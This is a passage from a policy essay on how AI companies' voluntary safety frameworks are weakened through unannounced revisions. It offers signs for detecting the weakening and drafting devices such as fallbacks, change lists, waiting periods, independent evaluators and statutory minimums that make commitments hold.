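This process can also spread good practices. Karnofsky had hoped that if there was strong political support for reducing AI risk, governments would treat companies' voluntary policies as a "floor" for regulation. A law that wrote the best of those policies into its text would have set such a floor, but SB 53 lets each company weaken its own policy.

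### Learning from experience

Companies often say their revisions reflect what they have learned. If that is true, we would expect them to explain what was wrong with an old rule and replace it with one that serves the same purpose. We would also expect them to strengthen commitments about as often as they weaken them, unless the early rules were mostly too strict.

Some revisions are consistent with companies correcting mistakes. OpenAI had a good reason to stop scoring models a second time with their safeguards on, and Google's new threshold for cyberattacks was closer to the harm the company wanted to prevent. In version 3.1, Google strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, as we might expect if it was correcting mistakes in both directions.

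Some of the early promises may also have been too strict. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky, who wasn't at Anthropic when it made its earlier commitments, now considers the whole strategy of making specific commitments a mistake. That is plausible for the highest security standards, which nobody knew how to meet, but much less so for most of what companies weakened, since SaferAI had found most frameworks vague or incomplete.

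A company that learns a rule doesn't work also has a reason to be open about removing it, because it can defend the decision. Yet in revisions for which companies published an account, they clearly announced only 8 of the 31 outright removals. They may have had good reasons for some of the other 23, but as Stelling and colleagues point out, outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a weakening when the company doesn't explain the change.

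## Signs that a commitment no longer binds

Even if a company doesn't explain why it changed a commitment, a reader can usually work out what the change did by comparing the old and new versions. Zhu points out that an auditor who works only from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. If a company has taken an old file down, the Internet Archive may still have a copy. The Midas Project also keeps a log, AI Policy Watchtower, of edits to AI companies' policies, including some that the companies didn't announce.

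A reader can judge whether a commitment still binds by checking first what the company has to do after a bad result, and then what counts as a bad result and who decides. The verbs are the easiest part to compare, but they are best left until last, because "we will" means little if the company promises only to write a report.

### Signs in the text

Stelling and colleagues recorded the xAI edit in this table and the list that Google shortened. Zhu found the number that Anthropic dropped.

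| Sign | Example | Question to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker verb | xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", then wrote "we may notify" | Could the company do nothing and still comply? |
| A lost number | Anthropic dropped a fourfold increase in effective computing power as a reason to retest a model | Could an outsider still calculate whether the rule applies? |
| A list turned into a general phrase | Google named four sources of evidence for checking its safeguards after release, then wrote only "post-market monitoring" | Which items could the company now skip? |
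| A named body turned into a generic one | Google replaced its councils with "the appropriate governance function" | Whom could a journalist ask about the decision? |
| A later trigger | Google's research threshold covered models that could speed up AI research, and now covers only those that have | What could go wrong before the rule applies? |
| A finding with no required action | Anthropic must report a high risk but doesn't have to stop | What must the company do after a bad result? |
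| An undefined qualifier | OpenAI "ordinarily" exempts some modified models from extra safeguards | Who decides what is ordinary? |
| A competitor clause | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival's are weaker | Could a rival's carelessness lower the standard? |
| A move into recommendations | Anthropic turned its strictest requirements into advice for the industry | Does the company still promise to do this itself? |

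The most serious of these signs is a rule that requires no specific action after a bad result. The company can then respond however it likes, so even exact tests and thresholds hardly constrain it.

A short edit can show several signs. When Google wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", it weakened the verb, added a qualifier and did not say who decides what is necessary.

An added word can also weaken a commitment while seeming to strengthen it. In February 2025 xAI referred to "qualified" outside testers, and by August they had to be "vetted and qualified". If xAI does the vetting, it can turn away testers who have the right skills.

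### Signs outside the text

One institutional sign that a commitment no longer binds is that the company can amend it alone, which is true of every company framework. A good test is whether a company could make a planned release compliant by editing its own policy that morning. It often could under California's SB 53, but it would have more trouble under the European code, which requires the company's framework to remain "state-of-the-art".

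An edit to a commitment is more suspicious when it comes just before the commitment would take effect, as with Anthropic's change to its rule on insider theft. Timing alone doesn't prove that a company was avoiding the rule. It would help to know whether the company could have met the old version, because the edit mattered much less if it could. The company could tell people whether it did.

Secrecy makes the other signs harder to judge. xAI, for example, publishes no account of its revisions, so nobody can weigh its reasons. Under the White House accord, auditors' findings may stay private, in which case the public can't learn whether the safety controls work.

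A law's sections on penalties and reporting deserve as much attention as its main duties. A reader who compared versions of SB 53 only on what a safety framework must contain would have missed the cut in the maximum fine and the narrower duty to report stolen model weights.

### One commitment in three versions

Suppose researchers propose this rule:

> Developers should test each new model on 50 simulated company networks. If it breaks into more than ten without human help, they should withhold it until an independent laboratory confirms that safeguards stop 99 percent of attempts to use it for such attacks.

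A company turns the proposal into policy:

> We intend to assess our most capable models for meaningful cyberattack risk. If we identify such risk, we will apply appropriate safeguards before broad release, taking into account comparable models already available.

A legislature later passes this law:

> A large developer must not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of serious cyberattacks. The AI Safety Agency may demand test results, appoint an independent evaluator and suspend a release. A court may fine a developer up to 3 percent of its annual revenue for breaking this rule.

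We can score each version of a commitment from 0 to 3 on Abbott and colleagues' measures of obligation, precision and delegation. For obligation, 0 is advice, 1 a stated intention, 2 a firm public promise and 3 a legal duty. For precision, 3 means anyone with the test results could tell whether a developer had complied. For delegation, 0 means nobody outside the company has authority over the rule, and 3 means public bodies can interpret and enforce it.

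| Version | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Company | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Statute | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The research version scores 0 for delegation because no laboratory has authority until someone adopts the proposal. The company version contains the word "will", but it scores only 1 for obligation because the firm promise depends on an assessment the company merely intends to carry out.

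Suppose a model breaks into 15 of the 50 networks, and its safeguards stop 90 percent of attempted misuse. The research version clearly requires withholding the model, but it doesn't bind any company. Under its own policy, the company can release the model by deciding that 90 percent is appropriate or by pointing to a rival's model. Under the statute, the agency can suspend the release and send in an evaluator. The company might persuade a court that the risk is reasonable, but it no longer makes the final decision.

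The statute is therefore much less precise than the research proposal and much easier to enforce. It may also last longer. Once most models can break into all 50 networks, the original test will no longer distinguish between them, but the agency can choose a harder one without asking the legislature. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that flexible wording can help a law adapt to new technology.

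Adding the scores together would be a mistake, because a high score on one measure may not make up for a low score on another. If the legislature had instead required each developer to follow its own published policy, and let the agency enforce that, obligation and delegation would still be high. But the agency would be enforcing the company's version, which allows the release.

### False alarms

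Cutting words from a commitment can make it more binding, even when the cut looks like a weakening. When Google deleted "for example", a list of illustrations became conditions for accepting a model. One way to check an edit is to ask what the company could do under the old wording that it can't do now.

A missing number matters little if it measured nothing useful, as with xAI's limit on dishonesty. A company can also change a number without changing its commitment. Magic, a small AI developer, replaced the test scores it had cited to justify one of its triggers, and Zhu judged the edit immaterial because the commitment stayed the same.

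A duty that disappears from a company's framework may still exist elsewhere. Before concluding that the company dropped it, a reader should search the companion documents and check whether a law requires the company to follow them. Anthropic's plans for security audits became less precise when the company moved them to a compliance document, but California may find the less precise version easier to enforce.

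Finally, a company's conduct can differ from its written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public version. OpenAI, for instance, kept giving outside testers access to its models after dropping its promise to do so. A weaker text therefore doesn't necessarily mean weaker safety work, but outsiders can't hold a company to a practice it hasn't promised to continue.

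### What automated analysis can detect

A comparison program can mark every changed word, but someone still has to decide which changes matter. Zhu examined Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 and found 15 marked passages. Six were editorial, and the other nine made up five material changes. For two of the five, Anthropic published nothing saying whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

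Counting words such as "must" doesn't reliably show whether a commitment still binds, because a policy can sound strict without telling anyone what to do. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) cites an analysis of 15 information-security policies in which about two-thirds of words like "must", "should" and "need" appeared outside direct instructions.

Research on climate pledges offers a better method. In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find climate commitments in companies' annual reports and classify each as specific or non-specific. Their Cheap Talk Index is the share of commitments that are non-specific, so a company with four non-specific commitments out of ten scores 0.4.

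Bingler and colleagues applied their index of cheap talk to 14,584 reports from large companies, covering 2010 to 2020. In an article on their earlier results, they wrote that climate commitments had increased by nearly 20 percent over the period, while vague commitments had increased by almost 80 percent relative to specific ones. Companies that publicly supported a voluntary disclosure initiative tended to have more cheap talk, while those that investors had targeted through Climate Action 100+ tended to have less.

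The index had a weaker connection to what companies did. Bingler and colleagues found no clear relationship over the whole decade between a company's score and the change in its emissions. From 2017 to 2020, however, companies with more cheap talk increased their total emissions more. Vague wording may be a useful warning sign, but it's poor evidence that a particular company will break its word.

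A similar index for AI safety frameworks could quickly show which ones deserve a closer look, but companies could easily game it. The company with a score of 0.4 could halve its score to 0.2 by adding ten precise promises about staff training, without improving any of the vague ones. The index would also not distinguish the company policy from the statute in the invented example, since both use undefined terms.

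Real disclosures can also be precise without committing a firm to anything. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) found that 43 percent of firms with no explicit climate commitment described specific, verifiable actions. A program that checked only for detail could misclassify such a description as a promise to continue.

Dong and colleagues measure a policy's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it. Each person reads the policy and a list of cases, and says whether the policy permits or prohibits each one. If *p* is the average share of judgments that the policy permits a case, the case's disagreement score is 4*p*(1 − *p*). An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and full agreement scores 0. The policy's score is the average over all the cases.

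Dong and colleagues tested this on 20 university speech policies, using language models to invent the cases and stand in for the readers. The simulated scores correlated moderately (0.48) with those from real people. A measure based on how concrete each word is was almost unrelated to the human scores. Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly also worked poorly. On a set of policies designed to expose this weakness, the direct ratings produced nearly the reverse of the correct order.

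This approach suits safety frameworks because it tests what a rule requires in a particular situation. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, someone could have asked readers whether the framework required misalignment safeguards for a model with high cybersecurity capability but unknown autonomy. If the readers had disagreed with each other, OpenAI would have known to fix the wording. But one moderate correlation, from a single subject, is not enough evidence to justify relying on simulated readers alone.

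Software also has trouble finding promises. *Climate-Eval* (Kurfalı, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available models on data from the Cheap Talk project. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best scored 0.79 at telling specific from non-specific text but only 0.71 at recognising a commitment. Long documents are harder. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (Kannan, Banafar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on finding forward-looking claims in companies' stock market filings. For every model, fewer than 18 percent of the passages it selected matched claims that human readers had identified.

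Nine of the ten models were worst at finding claims about organisation and culture, a category that includes governance. They may therefore miss changes in safety frameworks, where governance commitments had the most material changes in Zhu's data. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. The Claude models agreed closely with Zhu on the direction of changes, which suggests that software is more useful once someone has matched the old and new passages.

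Analyzing the wording alone can't show whether a company edited a rule to avoid it or whether a regulator has the staff to enforce it. Checking whether a company kept a commitment requires later evidence, and models do this poorly too. Kannan and colleagues gave eight models later filings and web pages for 1,000 claims, and their verdicts matched those of human readers only 18 to 44 percent of the time. The human readers couldn't determine the outcome of almost 30 percent of the claims.

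## How to draft a commitment that survives revision

A company can delete any voluntary promise, however well drafted. But it can word the promise so that a small edit won't make it meaningless, adopt rules that slow down and publicise changes to it, and give outsiders some power to enforce it. Companies and governments have already tried many of these measures, though rarely together.

### Put the whole rule in one place

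A complete commitment states the trigger, the action, the deadline and the person responsible, preferably in one paragraph. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex arose partly because OpenAI spread one requirement over several parts of its framework. If OpenAI had written the requirement in one paragraph, someone would probably have noticed before publication that the parts were inconsistent about autonomy.

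The deadline should apply to the result, such as a finished audit, and not just to hiring the auditor, as in the White House accord. Responsibility should belong to a particular office, such as head of security, so that the duty doesn't lapse when someone leaves. A company that expects to reorganise can add that the duty passes to whoever takes over the work. Google could have done this instead of deleting the names of its councils.

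### Give each number a fallback

A numerical threshold makes a rule easy to check, but the test behind it goes out of date. Once every model can pass the test, the company has to replace the threshold, and it may choose a looser one. A commitment can include a fallback that sets in advance what applies until the replacement is ready. If every new model counts as having crossed the threshold until there is a better test, the company has a strong reason to develop one quickly, which it would not have if the rule lapsed when the old test stopped working.

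That default may force the company to guard harmless models for months, and it may then want to delete the whole rule. A less burdensome option is to pair a measure that might become useless with one that won't. Anthropic once based its testing schedule on both computing power and elapsed time, so it would still have had to test after a set period if its measure of computing power had become useless.

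A numerical threshold also needs a rule about uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's November 2026 estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. In METR's main analysis, scores on a composite of many benchmarks rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Suppose a policy required action at 2. The company would have to act now if the rule applied whenever 2 couldn't be ruled out, but not if it applied only when the best estimate reached 2. If the policy doesn't specify which rule applies, the company can choose after seeing the result.

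### Define the qualifiers and guard the definitions

Words such as "appropriate" and "significant" are sometimes unavoidable, but the drafter can define them, as the European code does with "appropriate". It helps to give one example that meets the definition and one that narrowly fails. A company could also give the draft and some test cases to a few outsiders, as Dong and colleagues' method suggests, and rewrite any clause they disagree on.

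A company can weaken a promise by editing a definition elsewhere in the document. In July 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for automated research harder to reach but did not reword the promises that depended on it. The rules for amending a promise should also cover the definitions, footnotes and appendices it depends on.

### Make competitor clauses expire

Clauses that let a company loosen its commitments in response to a competitor tend to become broader with revision. Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to GovAI, the second version allowed this if a rival was merely about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

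A company that wants a clause allowing it to lower its safety standard can limit that clause by giving public notice before using it, having an outsider check the evidence for using it, and setting an expiry date. OpenAI's clause requires public acknowledgement, but OpenAI checks the evidence itself and the lower standard can last indefinitely.

These limits would have helped the two invented companies that lowered their safeguards in turn. Both began at 5 failures per 100 dangerous requests, and one reached 41 because each had overestimated the other's failures. If an outside laboratory had measured the rival's safeguards, it would have found no reason for the first company to lower its own. A ceiling in the clause would have kept both companies to at most 10 failures per 100, even with bad measurements. With a 90-day expiry, both would then have returned to 5 unless they produced new evidence.

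Outsiders can usually test a rival's model only after its release, so the clause should cover only released models. Companies might also renew an exception every 90 days out of habit. Requiring fresh evidence each time would make that harder.

### List every change and its direction

California and the European code already require companies to explain revisions, but Zhu argues that both require the wrong document. A company can explain why it changed its framework without identifying each commitment it altered. For about a third of the material changes Zhu studied, the company's account named only the general subject of the change.

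Zhu proposes a duty to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Microsoft's entry for one of its 2026 changes could have read: "Discussion of improvements to the framework: at least every six months, now every twelve. Weaker." Writing such a list takes little work. Even for Anthropic's largest revision, it would have been much shorter than the account the company published.

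Companies will be tempted to label a weakening as a clarification. The rule could prevent this by counting mixed changes as weakenings, as Zhu does.

Readers need both documents because a redline makes omissions easy to catch but doesn't show which edits matter. Zhu warns that companies could satisfy the duty in form alone by marking every edit without flagging any as important.

Readers also need the old text. METR set a good example with its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. It kept both versions public, with an appendix on how they differ, so readers can still find its original verdict, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew the earlier versions of its compliance document.

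A company can also publish a hash with each version, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. Zhu used hashes to record exactly which files the study compared. In 2025, Meta replaced its framework but kept the same version number. A published hash would have exposed the replacement to anyone who checked the new file against it.

### Slow down the loosening

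A waiting period gives critics, employees and regulators time to respond before a weaker rule takes effect. It should apply only to changes that loosen a rule, since a company that discovers a new danger ought to tighten its rules immediately. It also has to apply to any attempt to shorten or repeal the waiting period itself, or a company could repeal it and weaken a safeguard the same day.

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research new capabilities. A similar waiting period could apply to policy changes.

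A company could also bar itself from loosening a rule when a threshold is near. Anthropic narrowed its rule on insider theft eight days before announcing that the standard was in force. A bar would have prevented this, but the drafter has to define "near". The company could freeze the rule whenever it can't rule out that its current or next model will cross the threshold. Given how wide METR's estimates were, such a freeze could last for months.

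A freeze could also lock in a real mistake, such as a faulty test that flags harmless models. The company can avoid this by allowing corrections but applying them only to models whose training hasn't begun, so that staff can't change the rule to help a model they are about to release pass.

Finally, loosening a commitment should require consent from someone outside management. Anthropic already needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust for certain Risk Reports, and it could require both to approve any loosening of the policy. GovAI suggested a related step, requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain level of capability. Consent offers little protection if management chooses the directors or controls what they see, or if the Trust is unwilling to use its powers.

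### A legal minimum, and who writes it

A statutory minimum stops a company from lowering its legal duties by editing its own policy. Amodei proposed one in his November essay, calling it "an early outline". The proposal has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

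The proposed wait specifies an action and an approximate deadline, but legislators would still have to decide how much stronger a model must be for the rule to apply, and who measures the difference. They could easily make the rule ineffective by accepting a vague phrase like "substantially more capable".

Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", a term for an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow down, and asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. There is some reason to worry, because a speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage,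 and large companies can more easily afford resident evaluators.

Whether an industry has captured a rule depends mainly on who sets its terms and who can change them. Congress could take Amodei's five headings, exempt small developers and have a public agency write the tests. Rejecting the proposal because of its author would give companies more control, because they would keep writing their own rules.

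The objection applies more strongly to the safety standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the body would have no government oversight, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It could usefully replace outdated tests, define who counts as an independent evaluator and collect money for evaluations from the whole industry. But if each founder can block a standard, the body will tend to adopt whatever the least willing founder accepts. Giving outsiders a majority of the votes and publishing rejected drafts would reduce this risk. A law could then adopt the body's good standards while leaving a regulator free to set stricter ones.

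### Evaluators who can publish

An embedded evaluator works inside a company with access like an employee's. In October, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

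In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A maximum delay, like the one in the European code, would prevent these requests from holding back a report until it is no longer useful.

Evaluators inside a company can detect things that comparing texts would not reveal. They could ask engineers whether the company was able to meet a rule that it later changed, or check whether staff ran a promised test. But the public learns only what the evaluators can publish.

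METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much a company can still withhold. The evaluators freely shared their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Even so, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

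Brinsa reports that Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other labs how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep the details from rivals, but not from a regulator. A better rule would require the company to send the unredacted report to a public body and give each redaction an expiry date, since details about training methods probably become less valuable to rivals within a year or two.

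Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and runs on donations, though AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had affected the design of its pilot assessments, including a "silent exit option" for participants.

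METR's criticism of the February Risk Report shows that it is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but Gyges is still right about the lack of authority. A law could fix this properly. A company could partly fix it with a contract that guarantees access for two years and requires public notice if either side ends it early.

Funding raises a similar problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Until such standards exist, companies can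 use the term "embedded evaluation" for very different levels of scrutiny. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) also reports that evaluation is an immature science. Even a fully independent evaluator may therefore miss a danger.

### Protected reporting and fair penalties

Employees often know more than a visiting evaluator. Anthropic's staff can report possible violations of its policy through an anonymous channel. Such a channel works better if reports also reach a board committee or an outside evaluator, because the manager who receives a complaint may have approved the decision it concerns. The channel should cover contractors, whom California's legislators removed from SB 53's protections, and accept reports about misleading changelogs as well as broken rules.

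Fines for broken promises can encourage companies to make vague ones, so legislators could make excessive vagueness a violation too. California's vetoed SB 1047 came close to this by requiring protocols that an outsider could check.

They could also exempt companies from fines for honest mistakes that the companies promptly report and correct. The invented company with 80 checks a year, and a 2 percent chance of missing each, had about an 80 percent chance of breaking its framework at least once. If it finds and fixes nine-tenths of its misses within a week, and the law doesn't fine it for those, its chance of a punishable breach falls to about 15 percent (1 − 0.998^80), so its lawyers have much less reason to delete the checks. To stop companies from treating the exemption as permission to skip checks, the law could withdraw it if a company repeatedly missed the same check or released the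 model before fixing the problem.

### The cyberattack policy, redrafted

The invented cyberattack policy shows how these devices fit together. In the table, the company's old wording is on the left.

| Old wording | Redraft |
|---|---|
| "We intend to assess our most capable models" | "Before staff use any new model outside the testing team, the head of security will have it try to break into 50 simulated company networks." |
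| "for meaningful cyberattack risk." | "It crosses the threshold if it breaks into more than ten without human help, or if we cannot rule out that it could." |
| "If we identify such risk, we will apply appropriate safeguards" | "We will withhold it until a laboratory that does not depend on us financially makes 300 varied attempts to misuse it for such attacks, and none succeeds. The laboratory may publish every result." |
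| "before broad release," | "Until then, only the teams testing and securing the model may use it." |
| "taking into account comparable models already available." | "If the laboratory finds that a released rival model is equally capable and less protected, we may accept up to 15 successes in 300 for 90 days. We will publish the evidence 14 days before we do so." |
| No fallback | "If three developers' models each break into 45 networks, we will adopt a harder test within 90 days. Until then, every new model counts as crossing the threshold." |
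| No rule on amendments | "We will publish any loosening, including of this sentence, 60 days in advance, with a redline and a list of changes. The board's safety committee must approve it, and it will not apply to models already in training." |

The original research proposal required safeguards that stop 99 percent of attempts, but it didn't specify how many attempts the laboratory should make. If it makes only 20, safeguards that stop 90 percent of attempts have a 12 percent chance of stopping them all (0.9^20). That chance rises to 48 percent if the company can repeat the test five times and report the best result. With 300 attempts, even safeguards that stop exactly 99 percent would stop them all only about 5 percent of the time. The percentage would still be a poor guide if an attacker found one trick that always worked, so the laboratory should choose its own methods.

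The model in the earlier example broke into 15 of the 50 networks, and its safeguards stop 90 percent of attempts. The old policy would let the company release it, but the redraft would not, because about 30 of the laboratory's 300 attempts would succeed. That is too many even under the relaxed limit of 15, which would apply if a rival were careless. The company couldn't get around the limit by amending the policy, because the change wouldn't apply to this model. To release it, the company would have to improve the safeguards or openly break its promise.

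By Abbott and colleagues' measures, the redraft is about as precise as the research proposal, and the laboratory has some authority over the result. The redraft is still a voluntary promise that no public body enforces. A legislature could require the company to comply, but it would also need to set its own minimum in case the company later withdrew the clause.

### What if companies break rigid promises, or never make them?

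GovAI makes the best case against such strict drafting. Its researchers defended Anthropic's 2026 rewrite partly because they thought it "better to be honest about constraints" than to retain promises the company wouldn't keep. As they saw it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, used its competitor clause and played down the added risk, or dropped the promise openly. They preferred the last option, and had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

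Devices that restrict what a company can do, such as freezes, outside vetoes and long waiting periods, may lead it to promise less at the start, or nothing. It makes sense to save them for a few important rules that the company knows it can follow. No drafting technique can bind a company that refuses to make a promise, which is the main reason to have a statutory minimum.

The objection doesn't apply to lists of changes, redlines and public archives, which leave a company free to correct any rule and only require it to show what it changed. Fallbacks and expiry dates make correction easier, because the company has already planned for it.

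A dated waiver is an alternative to breaking a rule or rewriting it. If staff can't meet a deadline, a board committee could grant an exception of up to 30 days and publish the reason that day. The rule would apply again when the exception expired. Anthropic could have recorded a three-day waiver when it finished its evaluations three days late in 2024. If a company needed the same waiver every quarter, that would be good evidence that the rule was wrong, while a company that never needed one would find it much harder to describe a later loosening as a correction.

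If Anthropic had been bound by a 60-day waiting period and a duty to list changes, it could still have dropped its promise to pause when it did, on 24 February 2026. But it would have had to publish the new text by late December 2025. Readers would also have learned from Anthropic, rather than from Zhu, that it was dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.
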